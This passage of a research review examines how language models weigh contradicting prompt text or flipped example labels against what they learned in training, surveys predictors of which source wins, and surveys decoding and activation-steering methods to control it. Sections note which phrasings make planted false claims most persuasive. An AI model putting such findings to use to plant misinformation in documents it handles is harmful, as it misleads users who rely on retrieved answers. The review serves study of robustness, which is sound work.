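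Flipped labels and false passages also test different behaviors. Instruction tuning often trains a model to answer from a passage, and its data usually use words such as "positive" in their normal sense. Tuning could therefore make a model more likely to accept a false passage but less likely to accept a flipped label. The Qwen3 results are consistent with the two behaviors being at least partly separate, because post-training made these models accept more false statements but barely changed the flipped-label margin in the 4-billion-parameter model.

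## Whether the winner can be predicted

A forecast can use only what is known before the model answers, such as how well the model learned the fact, the characteristics of the contradicting text and the instructions in the prompt. Nearly all the research on these predictors concerns false statements about facts. For flipped labels, the closest thing to a forecast is the S-shaped function of the number of examples that Bigelow and colleagues fitted.

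### Persuasion and susceptibility

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, defined one score for a context and another for the subject of a question. The persuasion score measures how far a context *c* changes the probabilities of the possible answers *a* to a question *q*:

persuasion(*c*, *q*) = Σₐ p(*a* | *c*, *q*) ln [p(*a* | *c*, *q*) / p(*a* | *q*)].

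This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It is in nats, and zero means that the context changes nothing. The susceptibility score is the average persuasion score over many contexts:

susceptibility(*q*) = Σ over *c* of p(*c*) × persuasion(*c*, *q*).

If p(*a* | *q*) is an average over the same contexts, this equals the mutual information between context and answer, which is how much knowing the context reduces uncertainty about the answer.

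Suppose a model is evenly split between Warsaw and London. A context that raises London to 90% has a persuasion score of 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or 0.37 nats. A context that raises Warsaw to 90% has the same score. The score measures how much a context shifts the probabilities, but not which answer it favours. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) proposes a targeted score to fix this. In its simplest form, it is the change in the probability of one chosen answer. With London as the target, the two contexts score +0.4 and −0.4.

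All of these scores require running the model with the context, so they measure the context's effect but don't predict it. Predicting it requires knowing which contexts and subjects tend to score highly. Du and colleagues looked for such patterns in six Pythia models, using 122 kinds of fact. For each kind, they used 50 real subjects, 50 invented ones and 600 short contexts.

Relevance was the most reliable predictor. With open questions, contexts that mentioned the subject were significantly more persuasive than others for 95% to 100% of the kinds of fact, depending on the model. Familiarity with the subject was less reliable. In Pythia-6.9B, answers about real subjects were significantly less susceptible to context than answers about invented ones for 73 of the 122 kinds of fact with open questions, and for 61 with yes–no questions.

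Susceptibility correlated only weakly (−0.23) with how often a subject appeared near its answer in the training text. Common subjects were seldom highly susceptible, but rare ones could be either susceptible or resistant. Frequency is therefore more useful for predicting the winner when a fact is common.

The persuasion score didn't always identify the winner, even after the fact. With open questions, contexts that switched the model to the answer they contained scored significantly higher than contexts that left its answer unchanged for only 59% of the kinds of fact. With yes–no questions, the figure was 34%. One possible reason is that Du and colleagues approximated each answer by its first token.

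### How sure the model is

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) used a more direct sign of what a model knows, the probability it gives its own answer before it sees a document. They altered the answers in documents for 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses, sports records and dates. The lower that probability was, the more often the model adopted the document's answer, in all six subject areas.

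The size of the error in the document also mattered. Without a document, GPT-4o answered that the maximum daily dose of a drug was 20 mg, when the correct answer was 30 mg. It changed its answer to 45 mg when the document gave 45 mg, but stayed with 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg.

Wu and colleagues fitted straight lines to these trends, and the lines differed between models. For errors of the same size, Claude Opus followed wrong documents about 30% less often than GPT-4o. Someone who knew a new model's confidence and the size of the error could therefore predict the direction of the effect, but would have to measure the rate.

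### Five newer models

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Pruthvinath Jeripity Venkata tested five models with 9,970 calls. Most of the calls used 450 facts from PopQA, a set of questions about subjects with Wikipedia pages. Each question came with one sentence giving a false answer. Some prompts had only that sentence before the question. In others, the user first reminded the model of its own answer, or the model had already given that answer earlier in the conversation. In a smaller test with 100 facts, the model was told to use its own knowledge. The table shows how often the models gave the false answer.

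| Model | Sentence alone | After a reminder | After answering earlier | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 94.2% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 98.2% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 80.2% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

Jeripity Venkata concludes that a model resists more once it has committed to an answer. That may be right, but only the third condition's prompt began with "New source disagrees". Luo and colleagues found that models kept the right answer much more often when told of a conflict, so the announcement could account for some of the drop. DeepSeek's 53.4% also overstates its resistance, because it gave neither answer about a quarter of the time and kept its own only about 21% of the time.

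Claude and GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence less often when its subject was popular. When the models had answered earlier, Claude followed it 95.3% of the time for the third of subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views and 71.7% for the third with the most. For GPT-5.5, the rates were 94.6% and 71.0%. (The paper's discussion of safety mistakenly gives 94.6% as the rate for well-known facts.) Gemini's rates barely differed, at 96.0% and 94.5%.

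### A worked prediction

Jeripity Venkata fitted a logistic regression to these results. For Claude, it is

ln(odds of following the sentence) = constant − 0.391 × ln(monthly page views + 1).

This assumes natural logarithms, which fit the gap between the least and most viewed subjects. If a subject has ten times as many views, the log-odds fall by 0.391 × 2.303, or 0.90, which multiplies the odds by e^(−0.90), or 0.41. Suppose Claude follows the false sentence 85% of the time for one group of facts, or odds of 5.7 to 1. For facts ten times as popular, the predicted odds are 2.3 to 1, or 70%. The same tenfold increase would lower a rate of 95% only to 89%.

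A second analysis, which pooled all five models, gives a coefficient of −0.918. That is a little over twice as large as the first, probably because the second analysis used base-10 logarithms. Using this coefficient with natural logarithms would predict a fall from 85% to 41% rather than to 70%.

The regression didn't control for whether a model's own answer was correct, as Jeripity Venkata acknowledges, so it doesn't show that popularity itself causes the resistance. Many of the models' own answers were wrong. Without any document, Claude answered only 52% of the questions correctly and DeepSeek 40%. Models probably answer questions about popular facts more accurately, so page views may mainly indicate which answers were right. Llama's results support this explanation. After a reminder, it followed the false sentence 83% of the time when its own answer had been wrong and 57% when it had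 been right. The other four models showed no significant difference.

Another flaw was that some of the false answers were absurd, because a program drew each one at random from answers to questions of the same type. One made an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE the father of Rand Paul, a living American senator. Another named the film-maker John Farrow as the director of *Breaking Bad*, which began decades after his death. Jeripity Venkata found these by reading the 60 cases in which Llama had not followed a false sentence that stood alone. Most of the 60 involved facts that Llama had learned, and only a minority had absurd false answers.

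Removing all 60 weakened the effect of popularity on Llama but didn't eliminate it. Cramér's V, a measure of association from 0 to 1, fell from 0.34 to 0.16. Models may also recognize absurd claims about famous people more easily than those about obscure people, so the flaw could have inflated the effect of popularity in the other models.

### What the contradicting text is like

*Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of writing false evidence. The first replaced the correct name in a passage with another. For example, one sentence said that London was the capital of the United States and the site of the Washington Monument, but ChatGPT still answered Washington. The second had ChatGPT write a new passage supporting a different answer, and the models usually followed it. When two such passages both contradicted a model's own answer to a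 PopQA question, ChatGPT kept its answer 3.7% of the time and GPT-4 kept its answer 8.9% of the time.

When one of the two passages supported the model's own answer, these rates rose to 43.0% and 65.4%. With one supporting passage and two opposing ones, GPT-4 kept its answer half the time. On the most popular subjects, with one passage on each side, it kept its answer about 80% of the time. The order of the passages hardly affected GPT-4, but Llama2-7B kept its answer 33% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 83% when it came second.

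These figures probably overstate how readily models accept falsehoods. Before filtering, ChatGPT answered about as many PopQA questions wrongly as correctly. When its answer was wrong, the opposing passage supported the true answer, which may have fitted better with other things the model had learned.

A document may not need to be persuasive if nothing else in the prompt supports the answer the model has learned. Jeripity Venkata argues that coherence is the main predictor when a document stands alone, but the documents in that study were single sentences without supporting detail, and four of the five models still followed them at least 96% of the time. When Xie, Zhang and colleagues gave ChatGPT one passage supporting its learned answer and one opposing it, ChatGPT chose the opposing answer 57% of the time if the opposing passage was given in full, but only 19% of the time if that passage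 was reduced to its bare answer.

In tests by Fouilhé and colleagues, coherent passages raised the probability of the false answer by a median of 19 percentage points. But the passages were also longer than the bare sentence, so coherence wasn't the only difference.

The persuasiveness of a single sentence can depend on its wording. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, expressed each of 3,462 false claims in 19 ways and analysed 16 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They tested each model only on facts it had learned. A model counted as persuaded only if it accepted the false answer in one yes–no question and rejected the true one in another.

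Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" ranked significantly above average, as did formal wording, appeals to authority and sentences addressed to a child. Hedged claims, questions and reports of someone else's belief ranked below average. "Suppose London is the capital of France" also ranked highly, though a model may answer in line with a supposition without treating it as true.

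These are average rankings, so a wording that works well overall may still fail on a particular model. In the Pythia models, adding "definitely" made a statement more persuasive for yes–no questions, but in newer models the effect of confident wording didn't clearly differ from the average.

### What the task calls for

The instruction had a larger effect than anything else Jeripity Venkata tested. When told to use only the document, all five models followed it essentially every time. When told to use their own knowledge, three followed the document 12% of the time or less. Based on the regression, lowering Claude's rate of following the document from 85% to 8% through popularity alone would take about 50,000 times as many page views, which is more than the whole range in the sample. However, the second instruction also warned that the document "may contain errors", so the difference isn't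 due to the task alone.

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze varied the task while keeping the facts the same. They first asked each model which of two answers it accepted, then gave it a passage that agreed with that answer or contradicted it. One question was about the origin of grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. A model might attribute them to a boulder thrown up by an asteroid impact. A plausible contradiction would attribute them to Mars's gravity, and an implausible one to a dance party. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-14B, measured by word overlap with an accepted sentence for the first task and by accuracy for the last two.

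| Task | Passage agrees | Plausible contradiction | The same, with an explanation | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the sentence that answers the question | 78% | 80% | 83% | 81% |
| Answer from the passage only | 87% | 70% | 86% | 42% |
| Answer from own knowledge | 77% | 26% | 4% | 48% |

Conflict between the passage and the model's own knowledge did not hurt performance when the model only had to copy, but hurt it a lot when the model had to choose between the two. The explanation made the model rely more on the passage, which helped on the passage-only task and hurt on the own-knowledge task. Sun and colleagues found that repeating the passage also helped on the first task and hurt less on the second.

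Plausibility predicted the winner well only on some tasks. On the own-knowledge task, all six models did better when the contradiction was implausible. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage matched what it had learned, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an implausible one. But when Mistral-7B had to answer from the passage only, it was less accurate with plausible contradictions (29%) than with implausible ones (38%).

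GPT-5.2's 33.7% is also hard to reconcile with the result for GPT-5.5, which followed the document only 6.1% of the time when told to use its own knowledge. Both the model versions and the prompts differed. Sun and colleagues used longer passages, and their plausible contradictions came from datasets in which both answers were acceptable. Jeripity Venkata used one false sentence and a warning about errors. Even the strongest predictor therefore depends on what the passage contains.

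### Which predictors held up

Popularity is the most widely tested predictor. It predicted resistance in Pythia, in GPT-4 and clearly in four of the five newer models, but Fouilhé and colleagues found the effect in only 17 of their 31 models. It is therefore a reasonable guide to the direction of the effect in a new model, but a poor one to its size. Passage coherence was a more consistent predictor, with no exceptions among the 31.

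Edit frequency was a less consistent predictor. In *DynamicQA* (2024), Marjanović and colleagues found that facts with more frequently edited Wikidata entries were harder to override with a contradicting text, and that edit frequency predicted the outcome better than popularity. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect on PopQA, perhaps because its facts rarely change.

The division into three regimes (a document alone, a document against an active memory, and a task that determines the source) is partly an explanation after the fact. Jeripity Venkata uses it to reconcile earlier studies, and assigns some results to a regime according to how the models behaved. For example, reminding GPT-5.5 and Gemini of their own answers barely affected them, so the paper suggests that such prompts may belong to the first regime. But the same reminder did affect Llama and DeepSeek. If the regime depends on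 the model's response, it can't predict that response.

None of these studies fitted a formula to some models and then tested the same coefficients on another. Gao and Gao tested their attention formula on longer prompts, but it failed there. A stronger test would fix the coefficients in advance and apply them to a new model, with new facts and several wordings of the same question. Wording would probably be the hardest part, because Fouilhé and colleagues found that it could change the share of memorized answers by up to 95 percentage points in a single model. The regression for Claude has no term for wording, so its prediction of 70% applies only to prompts much like the ones it was fitted to. For now, the most dependable way to predict the winner is to test the same model on similar facts with the exact prompt it will receive.

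## Whether the winner can be controlled

Developers may be able to push a model toward its prompt or toward what it learned in training, even if they can't predict which it would otherwise follow. Some methods retrain the model, some adjust its output probabilities as it generates text, and others change its activations. Most of the tests used prompts containing false statements, so it's often unclear whether a method would also work on examples with flipped labels.

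### Training on meaningless labels

Symbol tuning forces a model to learn from the examples. Wei and colleagues further trained the instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM models on 22 classification datasets. They left out the instructions and replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, words and strings of letters, so only the examples showed which label to give.

The training data contained no flipped labels, but the models got better at following them. Accuracy against the flipped labels rose by 26.5 points in the 8-billion-parameter model and by about 34 points in the 62- and 540-billion-parameter models. However, the models started far below 50% and on average did not end significantly above it, so they may mostly have lost their preference for the normal labels. The tuned models scored well above chance on some tasks, which is better evidence of learning. One of these tasks was SUBJ, the subjectivity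 task on which even small models had reacted to flipped labels in the earlier PaLM experiments.

Symbol tuning takes fairly little training, since most of the change came within 1,000 to 2,000 steps. But it made the smallest model 6 to 7 points worse on prompts with normal labels, which suggests that it weakened the useful influence of word meaning too. The larger models improved slightly on those prompts. When Wei and colleagues mixed in ordinary instruction data, the models followed flipped labels better if symbol tuning made up more of the mixture. A developer who adds ordinary data to preserve the influence of word meaning would therefore probably end up with a model that follows flipped labels less well.

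### Training on the task itself

Bornschein and colleagues combined fine-tuning with in-context learning. They trained a separate copy of the model for each task, using sequences of several solved examples, and also put examples in the prompt at test time. With about 150 examples available, Gemma 2 27B averaged 81.8% on their reasoning tasks, about 9 points more than with fine-tuning alone. The 2-billion-parameter model reached 67.5% with the combined method, more than the 27-billion-parameter model scored with in-context learning alone.

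They also flipped the labels of Navigate, the task about returning to the starting point. The combined method did much better than in-context learning. Results improved further when they added an instruction, in both training and testing, that all answers were flipped.

This kind of control differs from override because the fine-tuning examples followed the flipped rule. Training put that rule into the weights, so the prompt no longer had to overcome them. The developer needs labelled examples of the new rule and a separate training run for each task. Symbol tuning requires neither, but it works less reliably on flipped labels.

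### Amplifying the context

Context-aware decoding leaves the weights alone. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, run the model twice for each new token, once with the context and once without it, and combine the logits:

adjusted logit = (1 + *α*) × logit with context − *α* × logit without context.

The constant *α* sets the strength of the adjustment, and zero gives ordinary decoding. For two candidate answers, let *m*₀ be the margin without the context and *m*₁ the margin with it. The formula becomes

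adjusted margin = *m*₀ + (1 + *α*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀).

In Bayesian terms, the method keeps the prior and counts the context's evidence 1 + *α* times. The table shows two invented cases. The margins, in nats, are for London over Warsaw as the capital of Poland, and the percentages are the probability of London.

| Context | Without context | With context | *α* = 0.5 | *α* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that the capital is London | −4 (2%) | −1 (27%) | +0.5 (62%) | +2 (88%) |
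| Describes London but doesn't mention Poland | −4 (2%) | −1.5 (18%) | −0.25 (44%) | +1 (73%) |

In the first case, the method makes the model follow a statement it would otherwise have rejected. In the second, the passage is irrelevant to the question, but its mention of London makes that word somewhat more likely. Ordinary decoding still gives Warsaw, but the stronger adjustment gives London because the formula amplifies any shift, whether or not the passage provides a reason for it.

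Shi and colleagues tested the method on NQ-Swap, a set of questions paired with passages that give another name in place of the correct one. With *α* = 1, LLaMA-30B's rate of giving the replacement name rose from 9.6% to 37.7%. Scores fell only for FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned model, on the original passages. Its 11-billion-parameter version dropped from 85.5% to 82.5%, perhaps because its training had included that dataset.

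In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, Tao and Agrawal (2026) found much larger losses. They tested three instruction-tuned models, and the table shows their main results for Llama 3.1 8B. The score counts true answers for the first two kinds of passage, but for NQ-Swap it counts answers that give the false name in the passage.

| Passage | No passage | Ordinary decoding | Context-aware decoding | Tao and Agrawal's method |
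|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the true answer | 58.4% | 77.6% | 60.4% | 84.4% |
| Suggests a wrong answer | 60.4% | 36.2% | 11.4% | 66.0% |
| NQ-Swap | 0.0% | 50.6% | 49.4% | 54.6% |

Context-aware decoding could cause a mistake even when the passage was helpful. One question was about who played Dumbledore after the first actor died, and the passage included the correct answer, Michael Gambon. The model gave that answer without the passage, and also with the passage under ordinary decoding. With context-aware decoding, it answered Richard Harris, the first actor.

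Context-aware decoding also brought no gain on NQ-Swap here. The prompt already told the models to use only the passage, which may have left less reliance on memory for the method to correct. In a comparison by Li and colleagues, however, the base version of Llama 3 8B improved from 18.5% to 34.7%.

Tao and Agrawal's own method mostly chooses between the model's predictions with and without the passage instead of amplifying their difference. If the two are similar and the prediction without the passage clearly favours a single token, the method uses that prediction. Otherwise it normally uses the prediction with the passage. It amplifies the difference only when the top tokens in that prediction are nearly tied, which happened for 1% to 2% of tokens.

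The size of the improvement on misleading passages is uncertain. In a smaller test with the same model and 100 questions of each kind, the method scored 31% with misleading passages, barely above the 29% for ordinary decoding and well below the 50% without a passage. The 31% is too far below the 66% in the main results to be due to chance, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

### Contrasting two sets of examples

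Peng, Ding and colleagues (2025) adapted the formula to demonstrations in *Enhancing Input-Label Mapping in In-Context Learning with Contrastive Decoding*. They compare the model's prediction from the normal prompt with its prediction from a prompt that keeps each label in place but replaces its input with one from a different class. Both prompts have the same format and the same labels in the same order, so subtracting one prediction from the other should mainly leave the effect of pairing inputs with labels.

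Across seven tasks with normal labels, this raised average accuracy by 1.6 to 3.1 points in six base models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. In five of the six, at least half of the gain came from one task, SUBJ. The choice of contrast had a larger effect. When the researchers subtracted the prediction from a prompt with no examples, as context-aware decoding would, Llama 3.1 8B's average fell from 77.6% to 73.0%.

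Peng and colleagues didn't test flipped labels, but the formula makes a clear prediction for tasks with two labels. If every review already has the wrong label, exchanging the inputs gives each label the kind of review it normally describes. The contrasting prompt therefore has normal labels. Using Gao and Gao's R for the effect of the demonstrations and P for the effect of word meaning, the margin in favour of the flipped answer is R − P on the flipped prompt and −R − P on the contrasting one. The difference is 2R, so the adjusted margin is

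(R − P) + 2*α*R = (1 + 2*α*)R − P.

The effect of word meaning cancels out of the difference, so the method amplifies only the effect of the demonstrations. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, R was 2.87 nats and P was 2.52. With *α* = 1, the average flipped margin should rise from 0.35 to about 6.1 nats, assuming R and P each have the same value in both prompts. If the model misinterprets the examples in a prompt, the method amplifies that mistake too.

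### One direction for context or memory

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for a single setting inside the network that determines whether a model answers from the prompt or from what it has learned. They gave models a false statement, such as "The capital of France is London", a question about it, and an instruction either to ignore the statement or to rely on it alone. A model scored a point only if it gave the right answer under both instructions. After fine-tuning on this task, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored about 95%.

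Activation patching showed that copying attention outputs in layers 12 to 16 from a run with one instruction to a run with the other was enough to switch the answer. The researchers then searched the residual stream after layer 16 for a single direction *u* with the same effect. They trained *u* so that exchanging only the part of the residual stream that lies along it would reverse the model's choice. To control the model without an instruction, they replaced that part with a fixed amount *c*:

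new *h* = *h* − (*u* · *h*)*u* + *cu*.

*h* is the residual stream at the last token. Setting *c* to 6 made the model follow the context, and setting it to −6 made it follow its memory. Controlled this way, without an instruction, the fine-tuned model scored 83%.

The same direction worked in the original instruction-tuned model, which scored 73% with it, far better than with written instructions. The base model scored zero without examples, but with ten examples it did better than the fine-tuned model had under the same control. This suggests that fine-tuning used a direction the base model already had. The control was much less effective in a version of the base model fine-tuned on the task. Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B also have such directions, but the researchers had to find each one separately, so the evidence for transfer is limited to versions of the same model.

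The main experiments didn't include flipped labels. The closest test used arithmetic, where the context might state that 5 = 9 and the question ask for (5 + 1)/2. Minder and colleagues report that models follow the context better when it states the answer than when they have to work it out. With flipped labels, the model has to infer the rule from several examples, so the control may be weaker. Minder and colleagues also found the direction by contrasting instructions, and models use partly different attention heads for instructions and demonstrations. Bigelow and colleagues did steer a model between normal and flipped labels, but with a vector made from that task. Setting *c* to 6 and then to −6 on a flipped-label prompt would show whether the general direction affects the margin too.

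### Heads that switch roles

Attention heads are a less stable target. Li and colleagues disabled individual heads in Gemma 2B on prompts about capitals and measured how much the probability of the false answer changed. The table shows the four heads with the largest effect after a single false sentence.

| Disabled head | Change after one false sentence | Change after a coherent false passage |
|---|---|---|
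| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

Two of the four heads had the opposite effect when a longer passage supported the same kind of false claim. A developer who chose heads by testing them on short prompts could therefore push the model the wrong way on longer ones.

Some of this reversal may be a side effect of disabling parts of the network. Removing almost any layer made the true answer more likely after a coherent passage, when the model gave the false answer nearly all the probability, but less likely on prompts without a conflict. General damage would produce the same pattern by making whichever answer was ahead less likely, so the table may exaggerate how much the heads' own roles change.

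The effects of disabling several heads also weren't additive. After a coherent false passage, the memorized answer had a probability of 3%. Disabling the single head whose removal helped most raised this to 12%, and disabling the top three raised it to 24%, but disabling the top ten raised it to only 14%. Li and colleagues explain that changing an early head alters the input to later ones, which may then behave differently than they did in individual tests. In their simplified two-layer model, removing the first head turns the second from a copying head into one that recalls the fact, so removing both is a mistake.

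Their method, JuICE (short for "Just Run Twice"), tries to avoid this problem. It uses four examples to choose heads, typically about five, and keeps only those whose effect has the same sign across several kinds of conflict. The model first runs normally while the method saves these heads' outputs. In a second run, the method adds a positive or negative multiple of each saved output, so each adjustment is based on what the head did in the unmodified network.

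Across six kinds of fact, JuICE raised how often Gemma gave its memorized answer after a coherent false passage from 0.2% to 73.4%. A version that made the changes in a single run reached 52.7%. The researchers chose the attention heads using only capitals, but the same heads also worked for athletes and book authors. With other heads and multipliers, the method can favour the context instead. In Llama 3 8B, it raised the average score on five tests of following the context from 43.4% to 66.8%, while context-aware decoding reached 51.2%. On NQ-Swap, though, the two methods were nearly equal, at 35.3% and 34.7%.

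### Following the context only when it should

Changing attention heads can damage other abilities that depend on them. For example, the heads studied in *Function Induction and Task Generalization* also help with simple ciphers. JuICE barely changed Gemma's accuracy on prompts without a conflict (78.1% before and 79.1% after), but those prompts asked for facts the model could recall from memory. Reading a new document would be a harder test, because pushing a model towards its memory is more likely to do harm there.

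Even if a control method had no side effects, users would still need to know when to use it. In an example from Fouilhé and colleagues, a model that learned in training that Argentina are the football world champions should accept a report that Spain beat them in the 2026 final, but not a false result that someone has planted. A setting that makes the model follow the context more will help it accept the true report, but will also make it more likely to accept the false one.

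Most of these methods rely on a person to make that choice. Minder and colleagues tested whether a model can follow either source on request, and left it to future work to have the model decide for itself. Tao and Agrawal's method makes the choice automatically, but based only on how much the passage changes the prediction and how decisive each prediction is. That may help when the passage has little bearing on the question, but a convincing but false passage changes the prediction a great deal, so the method would tend to follow it.

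In their tests, the model was supposed to reject the wrong answer in a misleading passage but accept the false name in NQ-Swap, even though both were false. An accurate correction and a well-written falsehood can also change a model's probabilities by the same amount. To tell them apart, a method would need other information, such as who wrote the passage, when they wrote it and whether independent sources agree.
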